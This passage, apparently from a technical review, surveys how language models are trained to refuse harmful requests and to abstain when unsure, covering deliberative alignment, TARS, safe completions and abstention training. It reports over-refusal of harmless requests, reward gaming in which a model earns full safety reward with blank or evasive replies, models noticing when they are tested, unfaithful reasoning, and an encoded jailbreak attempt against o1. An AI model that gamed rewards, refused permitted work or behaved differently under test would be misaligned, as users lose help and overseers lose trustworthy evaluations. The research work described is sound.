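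Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the grader penalizes any false refusal the model produces in training. When Mu and colleagues added the rules to the human-data reward model, the false refusal rate of a medium-sized assistant fell by 16 percentage points. However, when a larger share of prompts called for refusal, the model became safer but refused more harmless requests.

### Deliberative alignment

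A model trained with rule-based rewards has to infer the rules from its scores, because it never reads them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text of the policy directly. The method is designed for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought (working notes) before answering, and OpenAI used it for o1.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
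2. It adds the relevant part of its safety policy to each safety prompt. The model writes a chain of thought $z$ and an answer $y$ with the policy in view.
3. A judge model that can also see the policy filters out poor examples.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains.
5. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores new responses using the policy.

The loss in the fourth step is ordinary imitation:

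$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x), \qquad (z,y) \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid x, \text{policy}).$$

The model wrote $z$ and $y$ with the policy in its prompt but has to reproduce them without the policy. Since the reasoning refers to the policy, the model can predict that reasoning well only by learning what the policy contains. Kutasov and colleagues later removed an instruction in the same way when they taught Claude to reason about its ethics.

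In one example, a user who wanted to avoid the police asked o1 for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornography website. The user disguised the request by shifting every letter 13 places in the alphabet, and told the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, noted that the user was trying to trick it, and compared the request with the policy on facilitating wrongdoing. It then refused in one sentence.

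OpenAI found that o1 resisted StrongREJECT jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and better combined resistance to jailbreaks with willingness to answer XSTest's safe prompts. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method. The ablations, which remove part of the training to see what it contributes, are more relevant. In the accompanying paper, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) report that SFT on the reasoning gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason safely, which reinforcement learning then refined. They also report that the model generalized well to safety scenarios unlike those in training.

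In a related experiment on open models, *PolicyAlign* (2026) trains a model to reproduce the behaviour it shows when the policy is in its context. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary SFT on safety demonstrations reduced compliance with harmless requests that sound alarming from 94.4% to 81.6%, and the score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 53.4 to 40.4. PolicyAlign left the mathematics score at 54.2 and led to fewer false refusals than the other training methods. Learning from its own responses may have helped the model keep its skills, because it didn't also have to learn a different writing style.

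*Beyond SFT* (2025), however, found that supervised fine-tuning on safety reasoning could lower scores on science and mathematics benchmarks, depending on the dataset, and that reinforcement learning improved safety across more kinds of harm.

### TARS: SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with reasoning

OpenAI's ablations examined the stages of its own method, while *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) compared several ways of training for reasoned safety on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The paper's own method, TARS, starts with brief SFT on about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for harmful prompts. These examples are meant to give the model varied ways of reasoning for reinforcement learning to select from, so they don't all have to be safe.

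The reward in the next stage depends on the kind of prompt:

$$r = r_f \times \begin{cases} r_s & \text{for harmful prompts,} \\ r_n & \text{for harmless prompts.} \end{cases}$$

The format reward $r_f$ is 1 if the model marks off its reasoning correctly and 0 otherwise. A moderation system rates how harmful the answer is in each category, from 0 to 1, and $r_s$ is one minus the highest rating, or 1 if that rating is below 0.1. A separate reward model provides $r_n$, which measures how well the answer completes the task.

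In early runs, Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts, and the model could earn the full safety reward without any reasoning. If a user asks how to make a Molotov cocktail, for example, the model can earn it with "I'm sorry", a blank response or the remark that cocktails are sweet. The reward soon reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. Kim and colleagues therefore included ordinary instructions and harmless prompts that sound toxic in the final training mix.

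The researchers compared TARS with SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning without reasoning. They varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, then measured resistance to four kinds of jailbreak and compliance with XSTest's safe prompts. TARS had the best trade-off between the two. It also reasoned longer about ambiguous requests than about clear ones.

This comparison is fairer than most because TARS and the SFT alternative started from the same model and used the same prompts and about the same amount of computation. But the SFT model learned to imitate eight DeepSeek-R1 responses to each prompt, while the TARS model generated eight of its own and received a score for each. TARS could have done better because of its objective, because the model learned from its own writing, or because its bad answers received low scores while the SFT model copied any bad answers in its training data.

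Models rewarded only for the final outcome may still make false refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes models that either avoid thinking about unsafe interpretations and refuse by default, or explore them and then fail to return to a safe answer. It proposes rewarding the model both for exploring such interpretations in its reasoning and for ending with a safe response. This reduced false refusals in a 1.5B-parameter model.

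### From judging the user to judging the answer

A model can reason carefully about a policy and still behave oddly if the policy uses the wrong criterion. OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing depended mainly on whether the user wanted forbidden advice. If so, the model refused, and otherwise it complied in full.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two requests to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. Both asked for the current, battery and wiring needed to remotely ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 gave calculations and a list of recommended parts. The second opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 refused. o3 could have answered both, but the wording changed how it judged the user's intent.

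GPT-5 received the first version and, in its chain of thought, identified it as a request for highly actionable instructions on explosives. It declined to give any specifications, which is an example of withholding, but referred the user to fireworks safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets. It also offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit model with symbols in place of numbers.

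The training has the same two stages as deliberative alignment. In the SFT examples, the model chooses between answering directly, giving safe high-level guidance (a "safe completion"), and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A response can be helpful by doing the task or by offering good alternatives. Here is how the reward might treat three responses to the pyrogen request, with invented scores:

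| Response | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete specifications | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Standards, data sheets and an offer of a checklist | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Under refusal training, the first response would be best if the grader classified the request as harmless, and the second if it classified the request as harmful. The product is highest for the third response either way. A safety score of zero also makes the whole reward zero, whereas in the sum used in rule-based rewards, a high helpfulness score can offset a safety penalty.

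OpenAI changed its policy along with the training. The central test is now whether the response would make harm materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate. The user's intent still matters when it is clear. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information it could otherwise provide.

### What changed when OpenAI replaced refusals

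To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models resembling o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe completions. The models had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same fine-tuning data. The researchers tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A reasoning model judged the responses and sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use, which means they have legitimate purposes but could also help someone do harm.

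The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its safe responses were also more helpful, slightly for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. On this scale a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and useful alternatives can score 3, so the model could gain a point or two on malicious prompts by refusing more constructively, without giving users more help with their plans.

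The scale also makes false refusals harder to see. A professional who needed the pyrogen calculations would get no numbers from GPT-5, but the response could still be rated 3 for its checklist and references. If the request was legitimate, a plain false refusal rate would count this response as a failure.

Human reviewers reached similar conclusions without seeing OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's responses clearly unsafe. They found its response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

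The two models differed in both their example responses and their rewards, so the experiment supports the combination but can't show how much of the improvement came from the formula $h \cdot s$. Fine-tuning a model on the safe-completion examples and then training it with the old refusal reward would help separate the two effects.

When the safe-completion models failed, their failures tended to be less serious. Yuan and colleagues tested 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of the responses that broke the policy, 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5's had moderate or high potential for harm. GPT-5 also broke the policy less often, so its overall rate of such responses must have been more than 65% lower than o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, but severity also fell in the controlled pair, where the safe-completion model was as safe as its counterpart on the biology prompts and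 about half a point more helpful.

### OpenAI's 2026 system cards

OpenAI's more recent reports suggest that easy tests are no longer very informative about these models. Scores on the older tests had come close to the maximum, so the system card for GPT-5.6 uses conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. Its error rates are therefore much less informative about ordinary use.

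To estimate rates in ordinary use, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the final response, and labelled the results automatically. It did the same for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says most of GPT-5.5's drops in score from earlier models on the challenging tests were not statistically significant. One poor score came from requests to translate text with disallowed content. The policy permits such translations, so the grader was wrong to mark them as failures.

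After publishing GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI added a caution that finding no failures in the alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

### Does the stated reasoning cause the refusal?

Guan and colleagues hope that reasoning about policies will make models "right for the right reasons". But a chain of thought could instead justify a decision the model has already made through other computations. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites a growing literature in which models' written reasoning does not faithfully reflect how they reached their answers. Deliberative alignment could even encourage this, because its SFT examples pair policy citations with refusals. A model might learn to produce both whenever it sees an alarming word, without the citation influencing the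 refusal.

The encoded request to o1 is some evidence against this. The model had to decode the message to know what the user wanted, and it did so in its chain of thought, so that part of the reasoning was probably necessary. The policy discussion that followed may not have been necessary, because the decoded request alone could have triggered a refusal. Researchers could check by replacing the policy passage with one that permits the request and seeing whether the model still refuses.

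Reasoning may also matter more during training than afterwards. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it measures safety at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of use. If a model refuses just as well at those settings, most of its refusals don't require long deliberation, though training on the reasoning may still have taught it which requests to refuse.

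Whether a model's reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually causes the response, matters little to someone who only wants the model to reliably refuse the right requests. It matters much more when developers read the reasoning to find out what a model is trying to do. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, which applies deliberative alignment to covert actions, acknowledges that its results depend on being able to read and trust the reasoning. As a useful precaution, the reward models in safe-completion training score only the final response, so the model gains nothing directly by writing reasoning that a grader would like.

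### What a partial answer can give away

With safe completions, a model that tells every user a little may tell a malicious user something they didn't know, a risk that outright refusals avoid. The reward formula doesn't strictly enforce the policy, because a small violation raises the reward whenever it increases helpfulness by a larger factor than it reduces safety. In the pyrogen example, suppose the model adds a few specifics to its third response, which raises $h$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers $s$ from 1.0 to 0.8. The reward then rises from 0.60 to 0.64. The controlled experiment found a small increase in unsafe responses to malicious requests about illegal activities, though Yuan and colleagues think these responses were probably low in severity.

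A user could also ask for an overview in one conversation, a list of components in another and help with a fault in a third. Each response might be acceptable alone. Because the graders judged one response at a time, the experiment could not detect harm that builds up across several responses.

The reply is that refusal-trained models also leak harmful information, and they leak more when they fail. Once o3 had misjudged the pyrogen request as innocent, nothing in its training kept it from giving the details. A model that limits every answer to safe content depends less on guessing who is asking. The severity results support this argument for harms that require precise instructions, such as quantities or a working procedure. The argument is weaker where the general idea is the hard part, because even a high-level answer can then provide what the user was missing. OpenAI's policy tries to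 cover such cases by counting ideas for wrongdoing, as well as instructions, as facilitating harm.

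## Teaching a model to say "I don't know" by five methods

Whether a model should abstain depends on what it knows as well as what the user asks, whereas whether it should refuse depends mainly on the request. Models differ in what they know, so a set of "I don't know" examples that suits one may be wrong for another. Researchers therefore usually begin by testing the model they intend to train.

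Cheng, Sun and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open assistant, in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), then compared five ways of training the model on the results.

### Sorting questions into known and unknown

The questions came from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, with about 79,000 for training and 11,313 for testing. The model answered each question ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. A program marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer. This check agrees with human judges about 90% of the time on this dataset.

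A question counted as known only if all ten of the model's answers were correct. The training response was one of those answers for known questions and a fixed sentence ending "I am not sure what the answer is." for all others.

This is a strict standard. If the model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly on each attempt, the question is labelled "known" with probability $p^{10}$. That is 60% for a question the model gets right 95% of the time, 35% at 90% and 3% at 70%. Many questions labelled "unknown" are therefore ones the model usually answers correctly.

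Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had used a test that needed less computation a few months earlier. Their models answered each training question once, and a question counted as known if that answer was right. A model guessing at random on a four-option question would therefore have it counted as known a quarter of the time. In the main version of R-Tuning, the model learns to answer and then add "I am sure" or "I am unsure", which is a form of hedging. In a variant, the model learns to replace the answer to an unknown question with one of 16 statements such as "It is not known."

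Zhang and colleagues tested the variant on ParaRel, a set of factual questions such as where a person was born. Trained with it, LLaMA-7B answered 44.1% of the questions and got 86.0% of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered every question and got 63.7% right. The variant cut wrong answers from 36% of all questions to 6%, but also cut right answers from 64% to 38%. The labels may explain part of that loss. They came from the model before fine-tuning, when it got only about 38% of such questions right, so many questions labeled "unknown" were probably ones it could have learned to answer.

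The variant also abstained on at least 97% of questions with no answer, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal called the Leogoteo. But those test sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%. R-Tuning is still a common baseline. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies it to models that look up documents before answering, citing its "broad adoption".

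### Five ways to use the labels

Cheng and colleagues trained the assistant in these ways:

- **SFT** imitates the response attached to each question.
- **DPO** starts with SFT on half of the questions. The resulting model then answers the other half several times, and these answers supply the pairs. For a known question, the preferred response is a correct answer and the rejected one is "I don't know". For an unknown question, the preferred response is "I don't know" and the rejected one is a wrong answer.
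- **Best-of-n sampling** uses pairs made in the same way to train a reward model. At test time, the SFT model trained on half the data writes ten responses and the reward model picks one.
- **PPO** trains that SFT model further, by reinforcement learning, to write responses that the reward model scores highly.
- **Hindsight relabelling** is SFT on eleven versions of the data at once. Ten use different thresholds for "known", from one correct answer in ten up to all ten, and the last contains only abstentions. An instruction before each question states a confidence level, which is 1.1 minus the threshold. A developer can later make the model more or less cautious by changing this number, without retraining it.

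They also tried simply telling the original model to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know.

The table shows results on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches that none of the methods used for training. An abstention is right if the question was labelled unknown, and the truthful rate is the sum of right answers and right abstentions. All figures are percentages of all questions.

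| Method | TriviaQA: right answers | TriviaQA: right abstentions | TriviaQA: truthful | Natural Questions: right answers | Natural Questions: right abstentions | Natural Questions: truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 19.8 | 41.7 | 61.5 |
| SFT | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 15.9 | 54.0 | 69.9 |
| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 20.9 | 45.6 | 66.5 |
| Best of 10 | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 | 20.6 | 47.4 | 68.0 |
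| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 | 23.1 | 42.1 | 65.2 |
| Hindsight relabelling | 27.4 | 48.6 | 75.9 | 15.4 | 56.9 | 72.3 |

On TriviaQA, every kind of training beat the prompt, but SFT made the model too cautious. Of all the test questions, 45.1% were labeled as known, but the SFT model answered only 28.6% correctly. It abstained on 43% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly in all ten attempts. It answered 34.6% of the test questions (its coverage), and 17.4% of those answers were wrong (its selective risk).

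The 45.1% is only a rough ceiling, because a correct answer to a question labelled unknown still counts toward the truthful rate. At least 2.8 points of the SFT model's correct answers came from such questions.

SFT does not seem to have erased the missing answers, only made the model less likely to give them. Best-of-n sampling changes no weights after SFT, yet picking among ten samples gave right answers to 38.4% of the questions. The evidence would be stronger if the sampled model had trained on all the data, since training on only half of it may have left the model less likely to abstain. Best-of-n sampling had little effect on refusal in Janiak and colleagues' experiments, but here SFT had already taught the model both to answer and to abstain, so the reward model could choose between the two.

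One likely reason for the caution is that, on questions the model can answer, SFT only raises the probability of a correct answer, whereas the DPO pairs also mark "I don't know" as the response to avoid. The fixed sentence used in more than half of the SFT examples may also have contributed, since Kim and Kim found that a repeated opening makes refusal spread to harmless requests. The comparison can't separate these causes because the methods differ in both their data and their objectives.

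DPO also needed an added SFT term, which rewards imitation. Without it, DPO's truthful rate was 66.1%, no better than prompting. Adding the term with a weight of just 0.01 raised the rate to 77.9%. Without the term, the model sometimes failed to produce the fixed sentence for abstaining. The program identified abstentions by searching for that sentence, so some of the apparent failures may have been reworded abstentions. When the researchers counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly at least five times out of ten, DPO produced the sentence reliably, and its truthful rate was slightly higher without the SFT term (74.3%) than with it (72.4%).

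### Why the order changes on harder questions

On Natural Questions, SFT beat DPO, best-of-n sampling and PPO. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to preference training encouraging a model to answer more questions. Whether this helps depends on what share of the questions the model can answer correctly, which was 45% for TriviaQA but only about a quarter for Natural Questions.

On TriviaQA, switching from SFT to DPO raised correct answers by 10.7 points and lowered correct abstentions by 7.6 points. On Natural Questions, it raised correct answers by 5.0 points and lowered correct abstentions by 8.4 points.

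The difference in the mix of questions is enough to reverse the order. On TriviaQA, the SFT model gave 63 right answers for every 100 known questions and abstained on 84% of the unknown ones. For DPO the figures were 87 and 70%. If $u$ is the share of unknown questions, the expected truthful rates are

$$T_{\text{SFT}} = 0.63\,(1-u) + 0.84\,u, \qquad T_{\text{DPO}} = 0.87\,(1-u) + 0.70\,u.$$

The lines cross at $u \approx 0.63$. In Natural Questions, where 75% of the questions are unknown, SFT should lead by about 4.5 points even if both models handle known and unknown questions as they did before. Its actual lead was 3.4. The calculation is rough because some right answers came from questions labelled unknown, but it suggests that DPO fell behind because it made the model readier to answer, which lowers the score more when most of the questions are unknown. The DPO model doesn't seem to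 have become worse at telling known from unknown questions on the new dataset.

The truthful rate is also a poor guide to which model is most useful. A model that always said "I don't know" would score 75.4% on Natural Questions, better than any of the trained models. A student revising for a quiz would probably prefer the PPO model, which gave the most right answers but had the lowest truthful rate of the five. For someone checking drug names, a wrong answer could do far more harm than an unnecessary abstention, so the cautious SFT or hindsight model might be better.

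### Does the model learn its own limits?

A model could do well on these tests without being able to tell what it knows. It might learn that "I don't know" is usually the answer to questions about minor athletes but not to questions about capital cities.

Cheng and colleagues looked into this by training Llama-2-7b-chat on labels from two other models of similar size, Mistral and Baichuan. The table compares the TriviaQA results as percentages of all questions.

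| Source of the labels | Right answers | Right abstentions | Needless abstentions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama itself | 28.6 | 46.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 50.7 | 27.7 | 3.3 |
| Baichuan | 8.9 | 53.1 | 36.4 | 1.7 |

When trained on Baichuan's labels, Llama abstained on about four in five of the questions it could answer. One reason is that the other models' datasets contained many more "I don't know" responses, so abstaining was more likely to match the label on any question. The other is that the labels didn't match Llama's knowledge. If Llama knows who painted a picture but Baichuan doesn't, training teaches Llama to abstain on a question it can answer. Llama's own knowledge then becomes a less reliable guide to the label, and it has to rely more on the type of question and on how common abstention is.

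The experiment changed both the number of abstentions and their placement, so it can't show how much each mattered. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They measured how unfamiliar each TriviaQA question was to Llama 2 7B by sampling 12 answers and counting the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned one copy to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and another with the same number of "I don't know" responses assigned regardless of familiarity. The first copy abstained more as test questions became less familiar, while the second abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones. The difference therefore came from whether the "I don't know" responses in training matched the gaps in the model's knowledge.

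Kang and colleagues explain this with what they call a "blind guess". When a training example asks for a fact the model lacks, the model has little to go on in predicting the response. It can still lower its loss by learning which responses unfamiliar questions tend to have:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$ and $P$ is a single distribution of responses used for all of them. In SFT, the best $P$ simply matches how often each response occurs among the unfamiliar examples. If they all say "I don't know", the model learns to say so whenever a question is unfamiliar. If 40% of all examples say it, familiar or not, the model has no reason to abstain more on unfamiliar ones.

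The researchers also tested the idea on multiple-choice questions, without abstention. They chose training data in which the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. Models trained with PPO also fell back on a default response to unfamiliar questions, and whether they guessed or abstained depended on the reward for abstaining.

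This mechanism requires only that a model can distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, not that it has detailed knowledge of its limits. It also applies to reward models. A reward model trained on high scores for claims it couldn't check will tend to give high scores to other unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on responses from GPT-3.5 and another on responses from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. Llama's responses to unfamiliar prompts were mostly wrong, so the second reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims lower scores. The researchers then used each reward model to train Llama to write short biographies and plot summaries.

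| Training | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on Llama's own responses | 64% | 80% |

The RL model in the last row left out details it was likely to get wrong. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model named the sisters and placed them in a fictional town, while the RL model said only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine. Cheng and colleagues' PPO reward model was also trained on its own family of responses, which may have helped it identify gaps in the assistant's knowledge.

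Larger models may be better at this kind of self-assessment. After SFT on its own labels, Llama-2-70b-chat reached a truthful rate of 80.6% on TriviaQA, and needless abstentions fell to 10.8% of questions, although it knew more of the answers to begin with. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers chose the 70B model's final checkpoint after noticing that the one with the lowest validation loss abstained too often.

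### Tracing abstention to single training examples

Most assistants learn from general instruction data that nobody has labelled for abstention. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to find which examples in such data teach a model to abstain. They took 64,000 examples from an open SFT dataset and gave each one an influence score:

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z).$$

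Here $f$ is the average log-probability of suitable abstentions on 300 separate questions, and $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the imitation loss on example $z$. The gradients $\nabla$ measure how $f$ and this loss change with the weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the overall training loss. If an example's score is positive, giving it slightly more weight in training should make the model abstain more.

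In one example with a strongly negative score, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?" and the response compares them confidently. An example with a positive score has a user asking for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. The response says it can't provide one for a fictional character.

Luo and colleagues selected 1,600 examples from each end of the ranking, 2.5% of the data, for each of four pretrained models. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point on altered versions of the dataset. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. Replacing their responses with abstentions worked much better. In OLMo2-7B, rewriting the examples with the most negative scores this way raised the share of unanswerable questions on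 which the model abstained from 46.9% to 63.3%, while rewriting random examples raised it only to 50.2%. In Gemma3-4B, rewriting the examples with the most positive scores worked better, raising the share from 42.0% to 62.8%.

The training also made the model abstain somewhat too readily. In OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77.0% to 67.7%. The side effect was larger when the researchers used the same approach to strengthen refusal of harmful requests. Rewriting the most positive examples raised OLMo2-7B's score on harmful WildJailbreak prompts from 0.79 to 0.88, but its XSTest score fell from 0.52 to 0.25, which the researchers attribute to false refusals.

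The abstention tests used questions that nobody can answer or that rest on a false premise, such as when AI will take over the world. The right response to these questions is the same for every model, which may be why a ranking computed with a one-billion-weight model also picked out useful examples for the three larger ones. Cheng and colleagues' results with borrowed labels suggest that a ranking might not transfer in the same way for trivia that one model knows and another doesn't.

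### SFT and DPO on the same legal data

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, compared SFT and DPO on the same examples, which Cheng and colleagues had not done. They wanted reward models that could judge answers based on retrieved legal passages, including whether to abstain when the passages don't contain the answer. They trained Ministral-8B with each method on the same 2,540 preference pairs and with the same settings, though SFT used only the preferred responses.

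| Test set | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, 373 pairs | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| Legal questions, 156 pairs | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the preferred response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. For the legal set, the log-probabilities are averaged per token. On general questions whose passages lacked the answer, DPO raised the model's preference for abstaining from 30% to 78% of pairs.

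Franzone and colleagues point out that the test strongly favours DPO, because DPO trains the gap between the two log-probabilities and the test checks whether that gap is positive. This may be the right measure for a reward model that only ranks responses. But the researchers didn't have the trained models write any answers, so the results don't show that DPO makes a model abstain at the right times. Menezes and colleagues' DPO model, for example, learned to rank its training pairs without learning to refuse.

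The legal pairs also provide little information about needless abstention. In 91 of the 156 pairs, the largest group, the original rejected response was an abstention on a question that the passages answered. These abstentions were much shorter than the preferred answers, so a model could have told them apart by length. To prevent this, the researchers replaced short abstentions with confident answers written without the passages. A model can rank the altered pairs correctly by favouring the better-supported answer, without having to choose between answering and abstaining.

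## Reinforcement learning on reasoning and the loss of abstention

Cheng and colleagues set out to teach abstention. Developers usually use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve other skills, such as mathematics or coding. It can weaken abstention as a side effect, because a program that only checks for the right answer gives "I don't know" no credit.

### The hallucination tax

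In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models with PPO on about 40,000 answerable competition mathematics problems. They followed each problem with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. But the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

The models abstained on only a minority of unanswerable problems before this training, and they almost stopped abstaining after it. On UMWP, a set of word problems with no solution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or less. The researchers call this loss the hallucination tax, where a hallucination is a plausible but false statement.

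The remedy was to train on solvable problems that another model, o3-mini, had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a condition. In one problem, someone had erased a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard. The rewritten version no longer said that the list began with 1. A model with the usual training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained on rewritten problems worked out that neither the first number nor the length of the list was given, and abstained.

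The table shows the results of replacing 10% of the training data with such problems and giving a reward of 1 for abstaining on them. Each cell gives the percentage after the usual training, then after the mixed training. SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, and AMC 2023 is a mathematics competition.

| Model | Abstention, UMWP | Abstention, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
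|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

On three other mathematics tests, no model lost more than four points. The largest losses were on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. The 1.5B model lost ten points there although it had barely learned to abstain, so needless abstention probably doesn't explain all of the loss. That model did learn to abstain about 90% of the time when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data. But larger shares lowered accuracy on solvable problems. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from about 55% to 45%.

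Training on mathematics changed how the models handled questions such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they tested the models only on SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that abstained on everything except mathematics would have scored 100%.

### Which stage of training weakens abstention?

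*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention more broadly, with 20 datasets and over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information. In one, the user gives a dose of medicine per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. The benchmark counts any reply that avoids a definitive answer as abstention, even one that only adds caveats, so it also counts some hedging.

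The researchers tested how abstention changes during training using Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. SFT and then DPO made the 8B model abstain on more of the unanswerable questions in most categories. The last stage, PPO with verifiable rewards for mathematics and instruction-following, made it abstain on fewer. The 70B results were consistent with this.

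Questions with missing context were an exception, because abstention on them had already dropped sharply during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the SFT data contained few such questions. Each stage of Tülu 3 used its own data and objective, so the comparison shows when abstention fell but can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training problems.

The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants they were built from. Both learned to reason through SFT on reasoning written by other models, without reinforcement learning of their own. Imitating worked solutions can therefore also weaken abstention, perhaps because nearly every solution ends in an answer.

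These models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason longer made it more accurate, but its abstention either did not improve or got worse. A system prompt that described when to abstain made both reasoning models and ordinary ones abstain more. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness, but the prompt's effect suggests that the models had kept some ability to spot unanswerable questions and tended not to use it without the prompt.

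### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper compares this to a student guessing in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

If a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both errors and abstentions, a model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing raises its expected score however small $p$ is. Most benchmarks score this way, and a model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks for this reason. They think adding a few hallucination tests would not be enough, since developers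 would still compete on the main ones.

A talk on this work, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty for errors that depends on how confident the model should be before it answers. In an equivalent version, a right answer scores $1-t$, an error scores $-t$ and an abstention scores 0. The average value of answering is then

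$$p(1-t) - (1-p)\,t = p - t,$$

so answering pays only when $p$ is above the threshold $t$. With $t = 0.85$, a right answer earns 0.15 and an error costs 0.85. A model that is 70% sure would lose 0.15 on average by answering, so it should abstain.

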